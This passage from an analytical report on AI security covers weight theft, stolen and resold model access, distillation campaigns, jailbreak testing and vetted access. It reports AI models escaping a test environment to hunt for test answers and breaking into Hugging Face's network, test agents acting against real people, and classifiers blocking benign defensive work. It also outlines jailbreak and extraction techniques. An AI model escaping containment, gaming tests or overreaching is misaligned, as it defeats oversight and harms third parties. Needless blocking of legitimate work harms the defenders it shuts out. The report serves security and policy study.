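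A gang could rent 16 chips for about $35,000 a month, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. RAND's OC3 class includes operations with budgets of up to $1 million, so this would be a significant expense but not a prohibitive one. Compressing the weights fourfold, as developers sometimes do, would reduce them to 250 gigabytes, which would fit easily on a single server. A larger model would need proportionally more hardware.

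Running a stolen model would also take skill. Developers write their own software to spread a model over many chips, and a thief who had only the weights would need to recreate that software. A thief who had heavily compressed the file would also have to restore it, though this would cost much less than training a model from scratch. Such work is probably beyond most of the criminals Anthropic has caught, though a capable AI model could help them.

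The objection is stronger for large operations. Two servers might support a small group of hackers, but a gang that wanted a thousand agents working at once would need much more equipment. Renting it under a false name would leave payment and other records that investigators could follow. But a thief who couldn't run the model could still sell or publish the weights.

### The cost to research

A more serious objection is that strict security slows down the research it protects. Rosen said that better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access to information. With any of these measures, researchers may need permission for experiments they could otherwise run quickly.

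Anthropic's delay gives a rough idea of how much protecting model weights could slow AI development. Amodei considered a delay of at least six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that gap. But the delay overstates the effect of weight security alone, because the company also used the time to improve alignment and monitoring, and smaller research projects continued.

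How much security measures disrupt work depends on the level a company is trying to reach. Many SL3 measures, such as physical login keys and a second approval for access to the weights, add little work to most researchers' day. Hardened interfaces take effort to build, but researchers can then keep experimenting through them. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

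Anthropic's experience supports that distinction. In May 2026, after early work on isolated networks, it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its work, and it planned to put some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. It had not tested the matching physical security to the same extent.

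Developers may have to adopt some of these more expensive measures anyway to stop criminals. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If gangs can find many unknown software flaws, stopping them will require more independent layers of security than SL3 provides, and probably confidential computing.

The methods behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, according to RAND's report on algorithmic insights, so locking them down would disrupt research much more than locking down the weights. A company that only needs to keep a finished model away from criminals can restrict access to the weights file and still let its staff discuss their research.

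A company that does this alone may still fall behind competitors that don't. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Amodei also wants the law to require security assessments before a developer trains a new frontier model. An American law could spread the delay more evenly among American companies, though it would not slow their Chinese competitors.

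## Stolen accounts and copied outputs

Even a developer that keeps its weights perfectly secure can lose control of its model's abilities, through stolen accounts or through distillation.

### How outsiders reached Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a few people in a private Discord channel gained access to it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the channel as a place to gather information on unreleased AI models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used that person's credentials.

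They still had to find the model, so they guessed its web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the guess drew on data hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup. Those hackers had got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group had compromised, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

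The group used Mythos regularly for harmless jobs, such as building simple websites, reportedly so that Anthropic would not notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the break-in public on 21 April, two weeks after it happened. The group still had access at that point. Some accounts give other dates, such as Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026), which puts both the launch and the access on 10 April. But Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and Bloomberg dates the access to the same day.

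Most of this comes from one unnamed person, though Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Bloomberg's source also said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group seems to have done no harm, but that was its own choice. By avoiding security work, it also avoided the requests that a developer's misuse filters are designed to detect, so those filters are a poor way to catch thieves who make only harmless requests.

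David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought that if a Discord group could get in, China must have done so already, but this was a guess. In June, the White House imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic blocked public access to both. A person familiar with the decision said it was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). The suspicions remained unconfirmed.

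### The market in AI accounts

Most thieves want ordinary commercial accounts rather than restricted models. Security researchers call the use of someone else's AI account or computing power "LLMjacking", after the large language models involved.

Google's researchers found sellers on underground markets offering access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. That would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise free replacement credentials if the developer bans the account. An earlier operation resold access at 40% to 60% below the retail price, according to Techzine's *Google* (2026).

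The average price of an account more than doubled in 2026, even though the number of sellers grew sharply, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), a Japanese article on Google's findings. Demand has probably grown faster than supply, unless sellers have moved to more expensive accounts. Buyers mostly want commercial models such as Claude and Gemini, and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin.

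The thieves and the resellers are often different people. Malware that steals passwords saved in browsers now also searches developers' computers for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain keys in plain text. The criminal group UNC6780 collects such credentials and sells them to other gangs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). Others resell free trial credits, according to Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026). Operators known as "LLM Mixers" pool unauthorised access and route their subscribers' requests through it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

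When many customers share one account, a developer has difficulty telling them apart and learns little about any of them from the account's history. Anthropic found one account that a reseller was using to relay messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

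Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's stolen AI key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. The security company Sysdig estimates that, in the worst cases, a stolen account costs its owner more than $100,000 a day. TechRadar reports that bills reach that level in minutes, but it quotes Google as saying only that one thief ran up over $100,000 "quickly".

### Servers that anyone can use

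Some attackers don't need to steal credentials because companies put AI servers on the internet without requiring a login. The security company Symantec set up a decoy of such a server, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

Most of the 127,000 requests were checks on which models were available, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed settings files, so the total is not a count of attacks. Any server on the internet gets a lot of automated traffic. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a similar decoy that received over 113,000 requests in a month, of which only 23% were specifically about finding or exploiting AI systems.

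One request to Symantec's decoy was more worrying than the total. An attacker, thinking the decoy was a real model, sent it complete instructions for a hacking agent. The agent was supposed to find targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy did none of this, so the instructions are evidence of what the attacker wanted, but not of whether the agent would have worked.

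Other attackers steal only computing power and supply their own model. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group ran open-weight models on hijacked cloud servers, where no AI company could monitor the group's requests.

### Making stolen access less useful

An ordinary API key works until someone cancels it. AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026), which summarises advice from Kaspersky, recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire quickly. The customer's software proves its identity to a login service and receives a token that works for, say, an hour. A thief who copies the token can use it for an hour at most, whereas the ShinyHunters affiliates had three weeks. But some thieves gain enough access to issue new credentials. Google saw one try to generate more API keys, and another continually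 create and delete accounts to get around usage limits. A company therefore also has to restrict who can create keys.

Device binding ties a credential to one machine. The machine keeps a secret in a protected chip and uses it to sign each request, so a copied token fails on any other computer. Device binding doesn't stop malware from sending requests from the victim's machine, and it is awkward for cloud software that moves between machines. Accepting requests only from approved network addresses is simpler, but a thief already inside the company's network can get past that restriction.

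Spending alerts work only if someone reads them. At $100,000 a day, a theft that starts at 8 p.m. on Friday costs $250,000 by 8 a.m. on Monday. A hard spending limit stops the loss automatically, but it also stops the company's own work. John Hultquist of Google thinks thieves can hide especially easily now, because companies are still working out how much AI they will normally use. Spending controls also protect the customer's money better than they protect other people from misuse of the model. A thief can do serious harm with $50 worth of requests, and the group that reached Mythos might never have triggered an alert.

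That incident was partly a failure of supplier controls. Guessing an address should not give someone access to a model if the server checks whether that person may use it. A developer can require such a check, give each of a contractor's employees separate credentials for only the models they need, and keep the access logs itself. Lindner advised giving fewer people access. For Mythos, that would have meant fewer defenders repairing their software before attackers had similar models.

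Closing exposed servers is easier. The owner can make the server accept connections only from the machine it runs on, or at least require a login. The owner also needs to act quickly. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that attackers start trying to exploit a server within hours of its appearing in public scanning services. The harder part is often knowing that the server exists, since some are test systems that staff set up in a hurry.

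### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher and the one that learns from them is the student. A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. During distillation, the computer checks what probability the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote, then adjusts the student's weights to raise it. In the usual method, training minimises

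L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the student's probability for it. A token to which the student gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to this total. If training raises the chance to 50%, the token adds only 0.7.

A developer distilling its own model can train on the teacher's text and on the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose. An outsider usually sees only the text, which carries less information, and so needs more examples.

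A mathematics answer without the working teaches a student model little about solving the next problem, so copiers especially want the teacher model's written reasoning. They also use the teacher to grade answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used grades from Claude as rewards in training. This way, the student can learn from its own attempts as well as from Claude's.

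In distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's answers rather than copying its weights, and a small student may not be able to reproduce everything it sees. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contain little about either. If that holds generally, blocking answers on dangerous subjects won't be enough to keep dangerous abilities out of a copy. Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, and Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much any distillation campaign improved a model.

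### The campaigns against American models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a congressional committee. Google had stopped a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. Techzine reports that by September Google was describing campaigns that sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts.

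Anthropic's September report attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
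| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Better detection could account for some of the increase. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to what a company learned, since Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained some of their material by secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and showed customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, unknowingly sent surveillance data about an individual to an American company. Of the other two companies, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and MiniMax set up its own resale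 service through a shell company.

Anthropic competes with all these companies and has not published evidence that would let others check its attributions. But OpenAI and Google describe the same practice, and on 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies thought the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

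Even if the agencies are right that the companies' government knew what they were doing, it may not have directed them. The companies may have been acting as commercial competitors. Just Security says it is unsettled whether American law treats a model's outputs as trade secrets. It also acknowledges the objection that American developers trained their own models on material taken from the internet.

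### Detecting and frustrating copiers

An account used to copy a model's outputs can look ordinary on its own. At its peak, Alibaba conducted nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, which a programmer with a busy coding agent might also generate. In the February campaigns, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges over the entire campaign.

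Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Some resellers replaced banned accounts within hours, and one ran more than 20,000 accounts at once while mixing its copying with unrelated requests. The developer therefore has to find accounts that belong together. Anthropic looks for irregular activity in request metadata, links suspicious accounts to the services that resell access, and tries to trace the whole operation to one organisation. Even a mass ban may only delay the copying. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another group.

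Anthropic also uses classifiers to recognise attempts to extract a model's abilities, and can require users it suspects to prove their identity. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, to make its answers less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, the company stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. These measures also affect honest customers, who may want the full reasoning to check an answer.

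Copiers can keep trying until something works. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Nearly all the techniques failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Blocking 99% of them would still have left about 120 that worked.

Safeguards against misuse can prevent copying too. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems and gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. One developer acting alone may mostly push copiers towards its competitors, so developers have good reason to share what they know.

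### Whether distillation arms criminals

Just Security warns that distilled models could reach non-state actors. This would require the abilities to transfer without the safeguards, the copier to publish its model, and criminals to use it.

Distillation very probably transfers abilities. Alibaba is unlikely to have gone to so much trouble for useless answers, and Anthropic says the company used them to improve three generations of its Qwen models. But these companies can build capable models without copying, so the danger depends on how much distillation adds. If it lets a company publish a model three months sooner, criminals get three months' earlier access to a model they would have had anyway.

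Most safeguards do not transfer to a student model trained on copied outputs. The student might learn to refuse harmful requests if the copier leaves refusals in the training data, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals once the student's weights are public.

A company that copies another company's model by training on its outputs can choose whether to publish the result. DeepSeek published R1, which the White House's AI adviser said drew on OpenAI's outputs, and Just Security reports that companies that copy models this way commonly publish them. If a company instead offered its best model only as a paid service, a criminal would again need an account, and the company could add its own safeguards.

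There is much less evidence that criminals choose these copies. Buyers on the underground market pay for Claude and Gemini, although they could download other models for free. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. The group that ran open-weight models on hijacked servers was suspected of links to a state, and nothing indicates that it chose those models for any distilled ability. It is plausible that distillation will help criminals, but no case has been documented so far, and criminal use of downloaded models is hard to observe.

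Copiers help criminals more directly by buying access from resellers. These resellers rely partly on stolen cards and keys, so a company that pays them for millions of exchanges gives thieves a reason to steal more. The same kind of reseller supplied the studio behind the fake dating apps. Stricter identity checks on bulk accounts would hinder both copiers and fraudsters, even if no criminal ever downloads a distilled model.

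## Safeguards and vetted access in deployed models

Stricter identity checks keep out some fraudsters and people trying to copy the model, but others will pass, and some honest customers will later have their API keys stolen. A developer therefore also needs safeguards that work on people who already have access. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen traffic with classifiers, monitor and ban accounts, and quickly fix newly discovered weaknesses.

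### Refusals trained into the model

Trained refusals work best against people who ask openly for something harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September predecessors of its current models, reports tests of harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, run without the classifiers that normally surround the model. The model gave a harmless answer 94.67% of the time without standing instructions, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its website. Anthropic graded strictly, and some of the failed answers discouraged drug use but included practical details.

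Refusals become less reliable in long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers saw the model help users before it had established what they wanted, and relax limits it had set earlier. The model also has no way to verify a user's stated purpose, so it cannot distinguish a contracted security tester from a criminal who sends the same request.

### Classifiers

Anthropic screens Fable's traffic for hacking in two stages. A small program called a probe reads the numbers Fable computes while processing a conversation and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines only the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic's current system, introduced earlier in 2026, catches harmful prompts more reliably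 than the old one and costs much less to run.

Deciding what the classifiers should block is harder, because attackers and defenders do many of the same tasks. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories it used for Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block for the general public |
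| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing updates, analysing logs, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

The limits on Fable 5.1 are more specific. It is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which a program's own developers have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has. These classifiers don't cover fraud, though separate classifiers cover some of the subjects they leave out.

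Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. The margin also inconveniences honest users. The day after Fable 5's launch, Understanding AI's writer asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model.

Classifiers can also miss harmful work that is split into permissible pieces. Anthropic hired the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. Its testers spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws, and never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they produced a working attack with the help of a weaker model, using material from Fable that was permissible piece by piece. Fable was not shown the target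 or the overall purpose. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well unaided, but has not shown this by testing.

### Monitoring and banning accounts

Investigators look for harmful projects spread over many requests with tools that summarise large numbers of conversations, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes. Anthropic combines activity in its chat app, coding agent and API when it scores an account's risk. A customer therefore gains little by dividing a harmful project between Anthropic's products, but could still divide it between companies.

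Evidence of misuse in an account is often ambiguous. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for biology that could have contributed to weapons. It closed accounts because they combined sensitive research with attempts to hide it, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide). That seems a reasonable rule, but people also hide their identity for more ordinary reasons, such as living in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

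Developers ban accounts only after an attempt at misuse, and resellers have replaced banned accounts within hours. Bans are still useful because they limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the classifiers. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% for 1,000 attempts. If the developer closes every account after 20 blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker only about a 2% chance of success. The attacker would then need about 50 accounts on average, and buying them costs money and may attract attention.

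### A hundred thousand false alarms

Malicious users are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags honest people. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 990 malicious accounts and 99,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts would be malicious.

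Catching all 1,000 malicious accounts would hardly change this, since it would add only ten correct alarms and remove no false ones. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more. It would leave about 10,000 false alarms and raise the malicious share of flagged accounts to 9%.

People can review the flagged accounts, but at ten minutes each this would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for eight people. A large company could do that once, but not every day. A second automated check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave 980 malicious accounts and about 100 honest ones. However, real checks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag an honest virologist's account.

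The developer can also choose a response that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as sending the flagged request to a weaker model. A mistaken ban could stop a whole firm's work. Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). If each session had an independent 5% chance of a block, a user would have a 64% chance of at least one block in 20 sessions. In practice, the blocks probably fall mostly on people who work in security or biology and need the model for those subjects.

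### Repairing a jailbreak, and the suspension of June 2026

Some jailbreaks become known only after a model is released. The developer then has to reproduce the technique, train a classifier to recognise it, and check how many legitimate requests the classifier blocks.

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 within days of releasing it on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

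Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier that the company trained to block the reported technique. The classifier blocked it more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had been minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers very little, but weaker evidence about what someone with more time might have produced using the technique.

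The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic said it received no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). CNAS reports that officials acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. *One jailbreak made headlines*, by 0DIN, which sells jailbreak testing, instead attributes the order to a jailbreak that a well-known hacker had published. Anthropic disputed that jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The unconfirmed suspicions about a China-linked group may also have contributed. The Amazon report is the best-documented trigger, since both Anthropic and CNAS cite it, but the government may have had several reasons.

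Nationality was a poor test of who might misuse the models. The order shut out foreign organisations that were using Mythos to repair their software, but it would not have excluded an American criminal. Even so, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they now needed to check their users' nationality.

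Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's other tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 regardless of the other factors. An agreed scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. But a developer that scores its own failures has an incentive to score them low, and CNAS wants government agencies to reproduce jailbreaks and assess them.

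### Measuring robustness

Testers can measure how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, how often attacks succeed over many attempts, and how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests. They need the last measure because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other two.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how many hours experts need to break them. Its red team, which plays the attacker, found universal jailbreaks within minutes in one generation of models but needed several hours in the next. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the team's leader (Davies, 2025), describes a rise from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

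These times depend heavily on the type of harm. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A single time for a whole model can therefore obscure large areas with little protection. More capable models were not much better at resisting attack, with capability explaining only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the improvement in resistance to effort and investment.

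Results from 2026 are mixed. CNAS reports that by January Anthropic's defences had undergone more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April it found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended that jailbreak to long agentic tasks within days. CNAS doesn't describe the Fable 5 jailbreak as universal, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal one for that model.

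The testers used different techniques, so the gap between 1,700 hours and six hours doesn't mean that one model was nearly 300 times safer than the other. AISI's techniques are also probably better than most criminals'. AISI shares what it finds so that the companies can fix it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its times may therefore reflect a weakness that is fixed before the public gets the model.

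In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four models under identical conditions. It built a toolkit that recombines known techniques, sent several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

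| Model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The developers have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed. The costs are also for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Still, an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job, so excellent safeguards at two companies may do little to stop requests that a third company's model will answer for about the cost of a restaurant meal.

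0DIN tried a catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The June suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum and the improvement was probably smaller than it looks.

In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages and received feedback on whether the safeguards had blocked each one. Software could check whether each task's goal had been met, which avoided arguments over whether an answer was useful. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5. Gray Swan, a security company, used its own automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. It got useful answers to two of the ambiguous questions and none of the harmful ones. With no successes in 100 independent attempts, the true success rate could still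 be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence.

Fable 5.1's underlying model refused none of the sensitive but acceptable requests in Anthropic's test, and it refused 0.34% when given the website's instructions. The test left out the classifiers, which cause many of the complaints about blocked requests. Anthropic acknowledges that they still block some harmless security work. A security engineer would learn more from the share of defensive tasks that the whole system blocks, which was significantly lower for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, though higher than for Opus 5.

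Britain's access to new models for outside testing was uncertain in the autumn. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own AI agents acted against real people, and resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. In October a minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

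### Who gets the less restricted models

Vetted access gives the riskier capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. It helps when an attacker and a defender would send the same request, because the developer can also consider who is asking and why.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that maintain important software, had roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries by June 2026. Anthropic selects the partners and runs the programme in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic also has separate verification programmes for security professionals and life scientists. In September, the life sciences programme offered Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology, while verified security users had Opus 5 and were waiting for Mythos 5.1.

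Customers with an enterprise plan can get some of the benefit without this vetting by using Claude Security, which runs Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers don't control the model directly, so it should be harder to use for other purposes.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. Individuals can verify themselves, companies can request access for a team, and either can apply for higher tiers by providing more evidence that they are cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief US reported that by April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for defensive work and with fewer restrictions.

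OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists mostly large banks, technology companies and security firms. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits, partly to reach software developers who lack a 24-hour security team.

Approved users have to accept some monitoring, such as Anthropic's 30-day storage of traffic. OpenAI may limit the most permissive uses for customers whose data it doesn't keep, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Logs from a small group are much more useful than logs from everyone. If a programme has 10,000 users, ten of them malicious, the detector from the earlier example would raise about ten correct alarms and ten false ones, and a person could examine each one carefully.

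Checking identity doesn't establish intent, and a respectable firm may have thousands of employees. A vetted account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, and the Discord group reached Mythos with a contractor's credentials. Developers still have to monitor vetted users, although vetting reduces the number of people they have to watch.

### Whether restrictions disarm defenders

The case for restriction depends on what the strongest models can do without it. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's hardest simulated attack in just over five hours. The target was a company network that took five months to design and build. The model's safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A criminal group with unrestricted use of that ability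 would be a serious problem. But defenders want the same ability, and they usually obey the rules that attackers try to evade.

Over a weekend in July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It stole credentials and moved between several groups of servers. Hugging Face's security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried to use leading commercial models, reportedly Claude Opus and Fable (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). The services blocked the team's requests because the log contained real attack commands.

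The team then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this let the team do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own defenders were bound by one. A few days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers had been its own models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. Because no criminal had jailbroken or downloaded anything, the case is poor evidence about how criminals get round safeguards. It is still good evidence about defenders, who would have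 faced the same delay whoever was attacking.

Anthropic classes intrusion response and log analysis as benign. If the blocked model was Fable, the block was therefore a mistake rather than the intended policy. Better classifiers could make such mistakes rarer, and Anthropic said in September that its updated classifier triggered less often on this kind of work. But some mistakes will remain, because attack logs contain the attack itself. Hugging Face said that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

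Vetted access could make that distinction, provided that the defender obtains it before an attack, when there is time to apply. Hugging Face similarly advised others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Both preparations will be difficult for small organisations, which may have neither a security team to verify nor the hardware to run a large model.

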